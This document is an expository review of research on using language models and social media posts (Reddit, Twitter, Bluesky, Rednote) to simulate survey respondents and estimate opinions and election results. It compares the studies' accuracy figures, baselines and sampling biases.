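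On the questions with evidence, the model chose the user's own answer 36.1% of the time in 2019, 34.2% in 2020 and 36.3% in 2021. Its answers were off by about 0.9 points on average, compared with 1 point for choosing 1 every time if people's real answers were spread evenly from 0 to 3. The model's percentages are lower than those of Ravenda and colleagues, but the two studies scored different questions. A full questionnaire includes symptoms that the user never mentioned, and the right answer for many of those is probably 0.

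More text made the predictions worse unless the researchers filtered it. The model tended to rate someone who complained about being tired in thirty posts as more tired than someone who mentioned it once, which isn't necessarily true. When the researchers gave it every passage, the number of passages correlated at about 0.5 with the severity it predicted and at only 0.02 to 0.03 with the severity users reported. Keeping a small, varied set raised exact matches by 7.2 points in 2019, 3.5 in 2020 and 1.9 in 2021. With opinions, a model could easily mistake frequent posting for extreme views, for example when one person posts about immigration every day and another posted about it once.

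Summarizing the posts first did not help either. Manduru and Domeniconi also tested an older method in which a small model summarizes the posts and Gemma scores the summary. The scores matched 23% to 31% of people's answers and mostly underestimated their symptoms. A newer model would probably write better summaries, but a summary, like a written persona, can still lose the one detail that a question is about.

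It's unclear how much of this carries over to opinion surveys. People describe their moods on Reddit in the first person, which should make depression easier to infer from posts than views on pensions. But rating severity from 0 to 3 based on someone else's posts is difficult, and it may be easier for a model to tell whether a person is for or against something. The users were also unusual, as 8 of the 20 in the 2019 set had scores in the severe range.

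### Turkish votes predicted from tweets

In *Assessing the predictive power of social media data-fed large language models*, Barkhordar and Atsızelti (2024) combined survey data on the Turkish presidential elections with tweets. They had three OpenAI models (davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o) predict votes for Recep Tayyip Erdoğan or Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. They gave the models only demographic facts, only tweets, or both.

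Prompts with tweets usually led to a higher macro F1, the average of the candidates' F1 scores, but the tweets clearly improved predictions only for Erdoğan, not for Kılıçdaroğlu. A higher macro F1 doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become better at predicting votes in general. For example, if F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.70 for one candidate and stays at 0.70 for the other, macro F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

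The direction and size of the bias also depended on the model and the style of prompt. According to the abstract in the project's code repository, *Voter Behavior Prediction Using Large Language Models*, tweets reduce bias. The published abstract describes the outcomes as mixed, which better fits the uneven results for the two candidates. This inconsistency is a serious problem for pollsters, because a method that becomes more accurate for only one candidate's voters can still get the vote shares wrong, and with another model the error might favor the other candidate.

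### When people read the posts

A wrong prediction can mean that the model misread the posts or that the posts didn't contain the answer. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) helps distinguish these explanations because the study used human readers. If careful human readers can't recover people's survey answers from their posts, a better language model may not be able to either.

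The participants came from the COVID States Project, an online survey that questioned about 20,000 Americans per round and invited them to share their Twitter handles. The researchers studied views on Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines. They used survey rounds from April 2020 to February 2021 and sorted the answers into for, against and neutral. Then they picked 1,372 tweets on these topics by 1,129 participants, usually one tweet per person and topic.

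Five of the paper's authors read the tweets and judged what each person thought, even if the tweet didn't state it outright. Two of them judged each tweet independently, a third settled disagreements, and every reader rated how confident they were.

| Topic | Survey answers: against / neutral / for | Tweets where at least one reader was very confident |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 60% / 8% / 32% | 52% |
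| Masks | 15% / 18% / 66% | 72% |
| Lockdowns | 3% / 37% / 60% | 39% |
| Vaccines | 14% / 44% / 43% | 60% |

The two readers agreed on almost every tweet when both were very confident, but much less when neither was. Neither was very confident about 61% of the lockdown tweets, and on those their agreement fell to 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Confidence was therefore useful for human readers too, much as it was for GPT-4o when it guessed people's party.

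The readers almost never recognized people who had given neutral answers. On vaccines, 44% of respondents were neutral, so a reader who missed all of them could be right about at most 57% of people.

Among people who took a side in the survey, about 30% of those whom the readers judged to be for masks or vaccines had answered the opposite, as had about 25% of those judged to be against Trump. But the readers were right over 90% of the time when they judged someone in this group to be for Trump or against masks, vaccines or lockdowns.

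These percentages would be different in an ordinary sample. Joseph and colleagues deliberately chose similar numbers of vaccine supporters and opponents, but in their survey supporters outnumbered opponents about three to one. If the sample had the survey's proportions and tweets were misread at the same rates, only about 12% of the "for vaccines" judgments would be wrong, instead of 30%. But the share of "against vaccines" judgments that are wrong could rise from 10% to about 25%, because there would be more supporters to misjudge.

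The readers also had only one tweet to go on. With a user's whole history, they might have found a clearer statement, as GPT-4o did when it combined many Reddit comments. The study is a fair test of how well a single post reflects a survey answer, but it doesn't show how much a whole history could reveal.

### Why posts and answers disagree

Joseph and colleagues traced the disagreements to three causes.

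**People change their minds.** Many participants took the survey before they tweeted about the topic. Most of the mask answers date from May and June 2020, while most of the tweets came after masks became a partisan issue in July. Some people said they were extremely unlikely to get vaccinated, then got the shot and tweeted about it, so their survey answers and tweets differed even though both were true at the time.

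Some people had answered the same questions in several survey rounds, so the researchers could check how much of the disagreement came from people changing their views. Two survey answers from the same person agreed much more often than a survey answer and a tweet the same length of time apart, however long the gap. Something other than time must therefore account for much of the disagreement between tweets and survey answers.

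Timing may also explain part of the trouble with neutral answers. Surveys reach people while they are still making up their minds, but people seem to tweet mainly after they have decided. Joseph and colleagues conclude that Twitter may be a poor place to study how individuals change their views, although many people hope to use it for that.

**A post and a survey question can be about different things.** The survey question was about lockdown policy. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling, and most of these came from exhausted parents describing a bad day at home. A reader could easily take such a tweet as opposition to lockdowns, but many of these parents supported lockdowns as a health measure.

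Dana's post about the union vote has a milder version of this problem. Dana wants a union at one hospital, but the survey question is whether unions in general should have more influence. A person could want the hospital union and still answer "about the same."

**Both readers and participants make mistakes.** Readers found it hard to judge tweets that barely touched on the topic, such as a retweet of a friend who was selling homemade masks. Some participants gave handles that weren't theirs. The researchers removed handles such as @Google, accounts with more than 100,000 followers, and any handle that several people had claimed, but they probably missed some false ones.

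The way researchers code survey answers can add more disagreement. Joseph and colleagues added up the answers to four questions about lockdown measures, each scored from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 4 (strongly approve), and counted totals from 7 to 13 as neutral. Someone who chose 3 on all four questions approves of every measure, but their total of 12 counts as neutral, so a reader who judges their tweets to be in favor of lockdowns is marked wrong. People who said they were "somewhat likely" to get a vaccine also counted as neutral. Some of the neutral people whom the readers misjudged may therefore have leaned to one side.

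A better language model could reduce only some of these errors. It might avoid inferring that a tired parent opposes lockdowns, and it could give a probability instead of picking a side. But it can't detect from an old post that the person has since changed their mind, or correct a false handle.

### What people say in public

People also choose what to post with an audience in mind. When readers in the study by Joseph and colleagues misjudged participants' views, they consistently judged them to be more liberal than their survey answers showed. Twitter users leaned left at the time, and the researchers suggest that this may have affected which views people were willing to express there.

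*Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) used 390 survey responses and 20 interviews to compare what social media users said they believed privately with what they said they posted, on subjects including politics, religion and health. People were less likely to share their opinions if they had a larger audience, posted less often, or felt that their community didn't support their views. Those who did speak up often adjusted what they said to fit what they thought the group believed.

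The study relies on people's own accounts of their behavior and shows associations, not causes. Still, the pattern is a problem for simulating respondents from their posts. If a conservative in a liberal circle either says nothing or softens what they post, a model that interprets the posts perfectly will still place that person too close to the circle's views. More posts don't help if the person has adjusted all of them in the same direction.

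A model can predict what someone will say publicly without being able to predict what they would answer in private. In *Talking to Digital Twins*, Bowles, Duch and Sorescu (2026) built simulated versions of financial influencers from their X accounts and asked each simulation every day whether to buy, hold or sell a fixed list of large American stocks. When the real influencer made a public recommendation on the same stock on the same day, the simulation agreed with it 91.5% of the time.

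That is far higher than the share of matching answers in the depression studies, but the task is much easier because influencers post about stocks constantly and the simulation draws on their recent posts. If most public recommendations are to buy, always predicting "buy" would also score well. Stronger evidence is that the simulations already leaned toward a recommendation in the days before the influencer made it public, so they weren't only repeating that post.

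About 85% of the simulated answers concerned stocks that the influencers had not mentioned, so nobody knows what the influencers thought of them. Bowles and colleagues point out that people may not mention a stock because they have no opinion, they aren't sure, the post wouldn't get attention, or sharing their view would hurt them. The researchers compared the answers about unmentioned stocks with how those stocks later performed, and found that the ones the simulations favored did better over the next ten trading days. This suggests that the answers contained useful information about stocks, but it doesn't show that they matched the influencers' opinions. Bowles and colleagues say that a simulation represents a public persona and doesn't reveal private beliefs.

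Most questions in an ordinary survey are about things the respondent has never posted about, and the respondent answers them without an audience. To test a simulation on those questions, researchers have to ask the real person.

### Who drops out

Every test of this kind leaves out people who have no account, won't share it, or hardly post. In the American survey used by Joseph and colleagues, only 14% of respondents gave a Twitter handle. Of the 15,160 valid handles, only 7,943 (52%) belonged to accounts that had ever tweeted. For 1,000 respondents, these figures work out roughly as follows.

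| Group | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 1,000 |
| Gave a Twitter handle | 140 |
| Had ever tweeted | 73 |
| Had tweeted about Trump | 31 |
| Had tweeted about lockdowns | 25 |
| Had tweeted about masks | 17 |
| Had tweeted about vaccines | 12 |

These numbers are slightly too high because they assume every handle was valid. They also come from a period when Trump and the pandemic dominated the news. For a less discussed subject, such as farm subsidies, there might be no respondents left.

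The 14% doesn't distinguish between people who had no Twitter account and people who had one but didn't share it with the researchers. People without an account are missing from any simulation based on Twitter posts. A simulation that collects public posts without asking could still include people who refused to share their account, but its accuracy for them would be unknown because they weren't in the accuracy test.

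In linked surveys, the people who drop out have still answered the questionnaire, so a researcher can compare their answers with those of the people who stayed. A simulation based only on posts doesn't allow this check. Reweighting users by age, sex or region can correct some of the imbalance, but it assumes that a 60-year-old woman who tweets about vaccines thinks like 60-year-old women who don't. Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that this assumption is often wrong, because whether people speak up depends partly on whether they expect others to agree.

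Those who remain also post very different amounts. The 3,323 people who tweeted about Trump wrote 485,906 tweets about him, an average of 146 each, compared with 22 for vaccines, 16 for masks and 10 for lockdowns. A researcher who samples tweets at random will mostly get the views of the heaviest posters. To avoid this, Joseph and colleagues divided users into low, moderate and high activity and took similar numbers from each group.

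Alizadeh and colleagues warn that language models may show gender and political biases when an account has little activity, because the models then have to rely on assumptions. Researchers can avoid these biases by excluding quiet accounts, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues did, but then their accuracy figures apply only to people who post a lot.

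## Simulated populations built from posts and other online records

Few people both post a lot and answer surveys for the same researchers, so many studies don't require posts and survey answers from the same people. They build hundreds or thousands of personas from online records, have a model answer a survey as each one, and compare the percentage of personas choosing each answer with the percentage in a real survey of other people. This allows much larger simulations, but the comparison can't show whether any persona answers like the person it came from, because individual errors can cancel out in the percentages.

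### From Bluesky users to Pew respondents

*Synthia* is the fullest test of this kind with ordinary social media posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues began with about 170 million posts by 650,000 Bluesky users, each of whom had written between 100 and 1,000 posts in two years. They set the upper limit because longer histories didn't fit into the model that wrote the personas. That model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote a first-person life story for each of about 3,000 randomly sampled users, condensing about 3,500 words of posts into 311 words on average.

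The real answers came from two waves of the American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center. Eight questions from spring 2018 were about food, for example whether genetically modified foods will cause health problems. Six questions from November 2021 were about artificial intelligence, for example how excited or concerned people would be if AI programs could diagnose medical problems.

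Bluesky users are not a representative sample of Americans, so the researchers matched personas to Pew respondents:

1. A model reads a life story and answers questions about the person's age, gender, education, income and race. It answers each question 40 times, and the spread of its answers gives a probability for each option.
2. For each Pew respondent, a program multiplies the probabilities that a persona has the respondent's five traits. If these are 0.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the persona's score is about 0.10.
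3. The respondent gets the persona with the highest score. Several respondents can share one persona.
4. A model answers the survey questions from the chosen personas.

The five traits don't include party or ideology, so a liberal Bluesky user can represent a conservative of the same age, gender, education, income and race. This may matter little for questions about food coloring, but it would be a serious problem for questions about abortion.

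The main baseline was Anthology, a 2024 method in which Llama 3 70B generates life stories without using real people's records. Rahimzadeh and colleagues tried three small models (Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma) for both matching and answering, in all nine combinations per wave. The table shows the average earth mover's distance from the real answers, where lower is better. The human reference is the distance between groups of real respondents.

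| Survey | Synthia | Anthology | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 2018 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| AI, 2021 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

On food, life stories based on real posts matched the survey no better than invented ones (the difference was 0.004), but on AI they matched it somewhat better. Both kinds were still about five or six times as far from the survey as real respondents were from one another.

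Rahimzadeh and colleagues write that Synthia had the lowest distance in every configuration, but in their detailed results it was closer to the survey in only 12 of the 18 combinations. Anthology was closer in five, and one was a tie. The choice of models mattered more than the choice of personas. On the AI questions, the distance for the same Synthia personas ranged from 0.29 to 0.49, depending on which models did the matching and answering.

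A preliminary test with a single answering model included two more sets of personas. For the first, Gemma 27B also wrote Anthology's invented stories, which scored 0.34 on food and 0.49 on AI, compared with 0.36 and 0.34 for Synthia. The second was a set of short character sketches, averaging 33 words, that people had written to train chatbots. These scored 0.35 on food but did badly on AI (0.58). The content of the personas apparently made little difference on the food questions.

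Synthia's stories worked better than Anthology's on the AI questions. But none of these comparisons includes a demographics-only baseline, so they don't show whether the stories worked better than five demographic facts.

Timing could account for some of the distance. The people behind the personas wrote their posts after both surveys. Bluesky had not yet opened in 2018, or when Pew asked about AI a year before the release of ChatGPT. Opinions, particularly on AI, may have changed between the surveys and the posts.

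The simulated respondents also gave less consistent answers than real people. Real people who worry about food coloring, for example, usually worry about preservatives too. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to related questions go together, was 0.78 among real respondents for questions about food and 0.83 for questions about AI. For Synthia, it was 0.39 on both topics, slightly above Anthology's 0.34 and 0.35.

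Synthia's accuracy varied less across groups than Anthology's in four of five demographic categories, but the differences were still large. Synthia's earth mover's distance was 0.25 higher for the worst-simulated income group than for the best-simulated one, and Anthology's was 0.28 higher.

### How much of a life story comes from the posts

A life story can include things the user never posted. To measure how often this happens, Rahimzadeh and colleagues had a model split 250 personas into individual claims, search the user's posts for each claim, and judge whether the posts supported it. The researchers then checked the results by hand and corrected the errors.

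| Posts used to write the persona | Claims supported by the posts |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 58% |
| 20 to 50 | 62% |
| 50 to 100 | 71% |
| 100 to 200 | 75% |
| More than 200 | 75% |

For users with fewer than 20 posts, about two in five claims had no support in the posts. The share of supported claims rose until users had about 100 posts and then leveled off, with a quarter of the claims still unsupported. The unsupported claims include those that the posts neither support nor contradict, so they aren't necessarily false. Part of the problem is probably the life story format, which needs a childhood and some turning points that most people don't post about.

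One user's posts mention rejection emails, a sleeping cat and a tarot deck, and one post consists of art hashtags. The life story turns these into an artist's career in which the rejection emails are setbacks. It adds the discovery of "a local art scene", which the published excerpts don't mention. It also describes the cat as a companion of almost five years. The posts include the words "been together almost 5 years", but the user may have meant a partner.

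These percentages measure how faithful a persona is to the posts, not how accurately it answers a survey. A detail such as owning a cat can be faithful to the posts but useless for predicting someone's views on genetically modified food. An invented detail can also lead to the right answer by luck. The results from Rahimzadeh and colleagues support a minimum of about 100 posts for writing a persona, but they don't show that this is enough to predict someone's opinions, because the study did not measure how survey accuracy changes with the number of posts.

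Basing the stories on posts made them more coherent. A model found contradictions in 18% of Synthia's stories and 63% of Anthology's, although its judgments matched those of human judges only 69% of the time. In one contradictory Synthia story, the narrator comes from a wealthy family but wants to help their parents with living expenses. Greater coherence doesn't seem to have helped much on the food questions, where Anthology did equally well.

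The personas also retained some information about the individual users. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from two life stories whether one user followed the other on Bluesky. It was right 72% of the time, and 69% when given equally long random excerpts from the users' posts instead. Among users in one close-knit part of the network, the figures were 59% and 54%. People tend to follow others who share their interests, so this suggests that the stories preserved interests, but the test didn't measure whether they preserved opinions.

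To test that, researchers need the users' own survey answers. *Surveying with AI* (2025) describes a study of Steemit, a blogging site that pays writers in cryptocurrency. The researchers simulated respondents from users' data on the site and compared the simulated answers with the ones those users gave in a survey. The simulations were very good on factual questions and weaker on subjective ones, and their answers often varied less than people's did. The abstract gives no accuracy figures or baseline, so it is hard to tell how much the users' data helped.

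Lower variation is a problem even if the average is right. If half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5, a simulation in which everyone answers 3 has the correct average but matches nobody's real answer.

### Movie reviews and shopping compared with one fact

Lee and colleagues built personas from movie reviews, shopping histories and old survey answers, and included a demographic baseline. Their data included 1,079 movie reviewers with about 21 reviews each and 5,027 online shoppers with about 368 purchases each. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to turn each person's record into a persona and guess 11 demographic traits.

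The task was to predict how groups such as Midwesterners or people aged 30 to 49 had answered five US surveys. Claude answered the survey questions using each group's 30 most confident matches, and the researchers compared the results with the group's real answers.

The most important baseline was a prompt containing only the group's defining trait, such as "You are Male". Another baseline gave the model no information about the person, and a third specified only that the person was from the United States. The researchers also had Claude invent personas for each group without using any records. The table shows the total variation distance between the simulated and real answers.

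| What the model received | General Social Survey | Pew, guns | Pew, gender | Experiment on gender | Experiment on inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.311 | 0.241 |
| Country | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.139 | 0.314 | 0.204 |
| One demographic fact | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.130 | 0.323 | 0.204 |
| Invented personas | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.157 | 0.330 | 0.191 |
| Personas from movie reviews | 0.169 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.315 | 0.203 |
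| Personas from shopping | 0.163 | 0.189 | 0.160 | 0.309 | 0.208 |
| Personas from another survey (best source) | 0.167 | 0.195 | 0.149 | 0.320 | 0.205 |

Personas built from real records rarely did better than telling the model one fact about the person. With each source counted separately, they did better in only 4 of 30 comparisons, all on the two survey experiments. On the General Social Survey, a persona based on someone's movie reviews was no more useful than telling the model nothing about the person, and on the two Pew surveys it was slightly worse.

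Lee and colleagues suggest that personas built from narrow sources contain too much irrelevant detail. A persona based on 21 movie reviews is mostly about movies, and a model using it to answer a question about gun laws may treat a taste for war movies as a political clue.

The researchers repeated the test with two open models and report that the findings held. They mostly did for Llama 3.3 70B, but with Qwen 3 32B, personas built from shopping histories were more accurate than those built from the single fact on all five surveys, though by 0.004 or less on three of them. Records may therefore help a weaker model more. But on every survey, Qwen with shopping histories was still less accurate than Claude with one fact, so switching to Claude would have improved accuracy more than collecting the purchase records.

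### Personas in the wrong group

The single-fact prompt has a built-in advantage because its fact is always correct, while personas are grouped by the model's guesses about demographics. A persona labeled "male" may come from a woman's records. Three of the survey sources included people's true demographics, so Lee and colleagues could check how often the model guessed correctly.

| Model's confidence | General Social Survey | Pew, guns | Pew, gender |
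|---|---|---|---|
| High | 81% | 73% | 84% |
| Medium | 32% | 43% | 39% |
| Low | 39% | 40% | 38% |

Only the highest confidence rating indicated more accurate guesses. On the General Social Survey, medium-confidence guesses were less accurate than low-confidence ones. GPT-4o's top rating also marked its most reliable guesses when it inferred political party from online conversations.

Choosing the personas the model was most confident about did not solve the problem. Among the personas the researchers used, the trait that put a persona in its group was right only 55% of the time for the General Social Survey, 40% for the Pew survey on guns and 46% for the one on gender. This is probably because every group needed 30 personas, including groups for which the model was rarely confident. Race was fairly accurate (75% to 87%), but income was right only 25% to 35% of the time. Region was right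 25% to 34% of the time, and random guessing among the four regions would get 25%.

Errors like these distort the results even if every persona answers perfectly. Suppose 70% of men and 40% of women favor a policy. Among personas based on the General Social Survey, sex was right 58% of the time. If the errors are equally common in both directions, the simulated "men" are 58% men and 42% women, so 57% of them will favor the policy (0.58 × 70 + 0.42 × 40), compared with 53% of the simulated "women". The real 30-point difference shrinks to about 5 points, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that men and women mostly agree.

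Lee and colleagues then sorted the same personas by people's true demographics. The total variation distance fell in all 12 combinations of source and target survey, by an average of 0.016. The personas now did better than the single fact in 6 of the 12 combinations, up from 1 before the correction. For example, the distance for personas from the Pew survey on gender fell from 0.195 to 0.172 on the survey about guns, compared with 0.178 for the single fact.

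Adding the true demographics to the records from which the model wrote the personas gave worse results than sorting alone in 7 of the 12 combinations. The researchers found these personas shallower, and they tended to open with a list of facts, such as "33-year-old Black man living in the Northeast". A persona written without those facts opened with the person's views on spending, the death penalty and foreign aid.

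Personas can share a group's defining trait and still misrepresent the group if their other traits are unusual. For example, thirty personas of real men will misrepresent men if nearly all of them are college graduates. In a later test, Lee and colleagues compared each group's personas with its real members on all the other traits. Errors in the answers tended to be larger for groups whose personas matched less well (a correlation of 0.63, or 0.32 when they compared only the rankings).

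Researchers who work with public posts usually don't know the users' true demographics, such as age and income. They could ask the users, but then they could also ask them the survey questions.

### When more history helps

Answers to other questions in the same survey should be much better evidence than movie reviews. Lee and colleagues wrote personas from the answers to 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of 60 General Social Survey questions and predicted the answers to the rest. They repeated this with three different splits of the questions. The table shows the average total variation distance.

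| Questions used for the personas | Personas | Personas written with true demographics | One demographic fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.184 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.159 |
| 60% | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| 80% | 0.163 | 0.134 | 0.149 |

The distances in different rows come from different sets of test questions, so comparing columns is safer than comparing rows. With 20% to 60% of the questions, personas with true demographics did about as well as a single fact. With 80%, they were clearly better on average, and better in all three splits. At that point the model had about 29 answers per person, because the average respondent had answered only some of the questions.

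Personas without true demographics produced worse group estimates than a prompt with one correct fact in all three splits, even when they included the person's answers to 80% of the survey questions (29 questions). This is probably because the model puts many of the personas in the wrong groups.

Past answers were especially useful for small groups. With 80% of the questions and true demographics, personas outperformed the other methods most in the groups with the fewest respondents. These groups are also the hardest to measure with ordinary surveys, but the benefit depends on having dozens of answers from people in them.

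Most of these experiments ran only once, so differences of a few thousandths could be due to chance. The pattern across surveys is more reliable than any single number.

### Ten million users

A larger pool of users can provide more people from rare groups, but often with less information about each person. For *SocioVerse*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 71 million posts by about 10 million users. About 1 million were on X and averaged 30 posts each. The other 9 million were on Rednote, a Chinese lifestyle platform, and averaged only 4.5 posts, about as many as Dana has. Rahimzadeh and colleagues would have excluded most of these people.

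Zhang and colleagues described users by traits such as age, gender and party rather than with life stories. Several language models labeled a sample of users, and small classifiers trained on those labels then labeled the rest. For X users, the classifiers were 78% to 90% accurate, depending on the trait. This accuracy was measured against the language models' majority labels, not users' own reports. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the majority labels on X and 85% on Rednote, but they also had to infer strangers' traits.

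The researchers then ran three simulations, each with a different standard of truth:

| Simulation | Simulated people | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential vote by state | 331,836 | Election results |
| Household spending in China | 16,000 | Official statistics |
| Reactions to the release of ChatGPT | 20,000 | Simulated answers of other Rednote users |

To test the ChatGPT simulation, the researchers found Rednote users who had discussed ChatGPT, had a model answer a questionnaire on their behalf, and treated those answers as the truth. They did not compare the simulation with people's own answers. A close match therefore shows that the model answers similarly for two related groups of users, but both sets of answers could be wrong in the same way.

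The spending simulation did use real statistics. Llama 3 70B came closest, with an average normalized error of 0.026, and GPT-4o was furthest off at 0.051. All the models did worst on housing. But the researchers gave the simulated people incomes based on each region's official average, and the answer options limited how large the errors could be. The options for monthly food spending, for example, ranged from "below 500" to "above 1,000" yuan. Without a baseline such as choosing options at random, it's unclear how much of the accuracy came from the users' records.

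In the election simulation, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the right winner in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, DC), and Llama 3 70B did so in 43. Most states vote for the same party every time, so assuming that each state would vote as it had four years earlier would have given the right winner in 46 contests in 2020 and 45 in 2024. In the 15 battleground states, the models were right in 10 to 13.

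Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to test how much they mattered. They first removed the users' past posts, then also replaced each state's demographic makeup with a random one. The table shows the typical error in a candidate's vote share in the battleground states, in percentage points.

| Model | Full method | Without posts | Without posts and with random demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
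| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9 | 5.2 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.5 | 5.1 | 38.6 |

The posts reduced the error by about one point or less, while the correct demographics reduced it by around 30 points. Posts helped Llama predict the right winner in 11 battleground states instead of 8, but the other two models were right in 12 with or without them. The demographics included party and ideology, and party probably also explains much of GPT-3's success at simulating voters.

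### Estimating opinion without simulated people

Some methods don't simulate respondents. *SurveyPilot* (2025) describes a system in which language models collect opinions that people have already stated on social media and summarize them as survey results. On average, its results were 69% closer to real surveys than those of methods that generate opinions, and 51% closer than those of methods that use simulated people. These are relative improvements, so the results could still be far from the real surveys.

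A model can also directly estimate what share of people will choose each answer, without using any individual's posts. Mao, Tao and Wang tested this in *MindVote* (2026) with polls from Reddit and Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. They collected 1,959 polls with more than 100 votes each and added a machine translation of each, for a total of 3,918. The models received the question, the options and a short description of the platform and topic, for example that 58% of Reddit's users are American. They then predicted the share of votes for each option.

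Mao and colleagues compared the predictions with the actual votes on the platform, using a version of earth mover's distance in which 1 is a perfect match. A baseline that gave every option the same share scored 0.701. The ceiling was 0.972, the score for a random subset of a poll's voters compared with the full result. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, did best with 0.892, about 70% of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. It correctly predicted the most popular option in 58% of polls, compared with 31% for the baseline.

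Removing the short descriptions lowered scores by about 6% on average and 4% for o3. At least for predicting what Reddit users think, a simulation built from thousands of users' histories would need to beat the method that uses short descriptions, which takes much less work, to be worth the effort.

Average accuracy across models was highest for social issues (0.863) and lowest for technology (0.830). Some errors came from a lack of information about users' habits on a platform. In a Reddit poll about whether people call the site "X" or "Twitter", Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted that users had adopted the new name, but many still used the old one. Models from Chinese companies tended to do better on Weibo and Western models on Reddit, and translating the polls made little difference. The models therefore seem to differ in what they have learned about each platform's users, not just in how well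 they process the language.

Training on ordinary surveys did not help with these polls. A version of Llama 3 70B that other researchers trained on survey answers scored 0.805, while the standard chat version scored 0.844. Two pairs of smaller models showed the same pattern. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the survey-trained models started from raw versions without the chat training that helps a model follow instructions. But platform polls and surveys also measure different groups. Anyone who sees a Reddit poll can vote in it, so a model that predicts its result perfectly could still be wrong about the public.

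## Election polls taken from social media accounts

Elections are a good test of opinion estimates based on posts because the estimates can be checked against the vote count, while on most survey questions nobody knows what the whole public really thinks. A study by Cerina and Duch, published in *Royal Society Open Science* in March 2026, reconstructs the 2020 US presidential race using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now old. In 2024, Cerina ran five polls during the campaign with PoSSUM, using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

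### From accounts to vote shares

PoSSUM follows the order of an ordinary online poll, except that nobody answers any questions:

1. A program finds X users through recent posts about the candidates and trending topics, and drops unsuitable accounts, including any with no stated location.
2. GPT-4o guesses each user's sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote from the profile and usually a single post. The user stays in the sample only if there is still room in the quota for that kind of person. In one example with a target of 1,500 users, there were three places for white women aged 25 to 34 with household incomes of $25,000 to $50,000 who had voted Democratic.
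3. The program downloads the user's latest posts, and GPT-4o fills in a survey form from the posts, profile text and profile picture. It infers the vote in four differently worded ways, and the most common answer counts.
4. A statistical model estimates each candidate's support within each population group.
5. Post-stratification combines the groups according to their true sizes.

The last step is easiest to see with two groups.

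| Group | Share of population | Share of sample | In favor, in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 40% |

The raw sample gives 58% in favor (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40). Weighting each group by its true share lowers the estimate to 46% (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40).

The new figure is right only if the members of group B who post think like the members who don't. If 50% of all group B members are in favor, true overall support is 54% (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50). Reweighting has then turned an estimate 4 points too high into one 8 points too low. Researchers can't detect this error from the sample, because it contains only people who post.

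Real polls use far more groups. The 2020 study divided the population into 117,844 groups by state, sex, race, age, education, income and 2016 vote, so most groups had nobody in the sample. The statistical model in step 4, a multilevel regression, fills these gaps by estimating an effect for each trait and adding them up. If the sample has no older Black women from Idaho, the model combines its estimates for older people, Black people, women and Idahoans. It also pulls estimates based on few people toward the average, which prevents extreme estimates but makes very Republican and very Democratic states look too moderate.

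### The 2020 election, reconstructed

Cerina and Duch collected about 3 million tweets containing "Biden" or "Trump" from 492,539 users. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled one sample of 4,459 of these users from ten tweets each and a second sample of 30,154 from five tweets each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, also labeled most of the first sample.

The workers and the model mostly agreed about the 2020 vote. In the published comparison, they gave the same label to 81% of 3,537 users, and when both chose a major party, they chose the same one 97% of the time. They agreed much less about who would not vote. Of the 354 users the workers labeled as nonvoters, the model labeled only 71 that way.

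Agreement between the human and GPT-3.5 Turbo labels was moderate on demographics, except for education, where it was no better than chance. Cerina and Duch estimate that replacing a human labeler with GPT-3.5 Turbo would add 590 people to the top income bracket in a sample of 1,000. Neither set of labels is ground truth, because nobody asked the users. Post-stratification depends on these labels, so if a model puts half the sample in the wrong income bracket, reweighting by income gives extra weight to the wrong people.

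The sample also contained too many Biden supporters, even within groups, so the researchers corrected it using national polling averages. Suppose 65% of a sample supports the Democrat, while the polls put national support at 50%. The odds of support are 65 to 35, or 1.86, in the sample and 1 in the polls. The correction divides every group's odds by 1.86, so a group at 65% drops to 50% and a group at 80% drops to 68%. The overall level of support then comes largely from ordinary polls, and the tweets can mostly add information about how states and groups differ. Cerina and Duch say the method is meant for estimating support in small areas when a national figure already exists.

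The table shows the errors in the estimated Republican lead over the Democrats by state. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight than a plain average does.

| Source of the estimate | Typical error, points | Average lean, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten tweets per user | 6 | 5 too Democratic |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, five tweets per user | 10 | 9 too Democratic |
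| Mechanical Turk workers reading tweets | 11 | 9 too Democratic |
| Survey of the workers' own views | 9 | None |
| American National Election Studies | 3 | None |
| Forecast by the website FiveThirtyEight | 5 | 4 too Democratic |
| 2016 results plus the national swing | 3 | 1 too Republican |

Ten tweets per user gave better estimates than five, even though the five-tweet sample was almost seven times as large. The five-tweet sample's 90% ranges were also much too narrow. They should have contained the true lead in 90% of states but did so in only 14%, compared with 65% for the ten-tweet sample. Adding more users narrows the ranges without removing the bias.

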